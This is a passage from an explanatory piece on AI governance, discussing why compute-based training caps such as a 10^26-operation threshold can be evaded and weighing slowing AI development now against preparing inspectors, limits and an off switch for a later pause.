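Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cap at that level, which is also the threshold in California's law, would not have stopped them. Companies could set thresholds on several measures, such as perplexity, computing power and performance on long tasks, and count the limit as reached when a model passed any one threshold. This would make the limit harder to evade but cause more false alarms.

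### Slowing now and being able to slow later

A company or government can prepare to slow AI development without slowing it yet. Slowing now gives up benefits immediately, and how much safety it gains depends on what researchers can learn from present systems. Preparing means agreeing on limits, training inspectors and building an off switch. If AI turns out to be safe, preparing will have sacrificed much less than slowing now, though officials could misuse the powers it gives them.

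Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause depends on this preparation. The pause would come close to launch, when the pressure to go ahead was greatest. If the leading developer was three months ahead and needed 15 months to make its system safe, it would have to persuade its rivals to stop for a year. Negotiators could hardly draft such an agreement and work out how to verify it in the three months before a rival caught up.

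Slowing now can therefore be worthwhile even if a later pause would do more for safety. If inspectors need three years to prepare and AGI is two years away, a one-year slowdown would let them finish in time. But if nobody uses the extra year to prepare, people may conclude that the slowdown was pointless and be less willing to accept another when it matters more.
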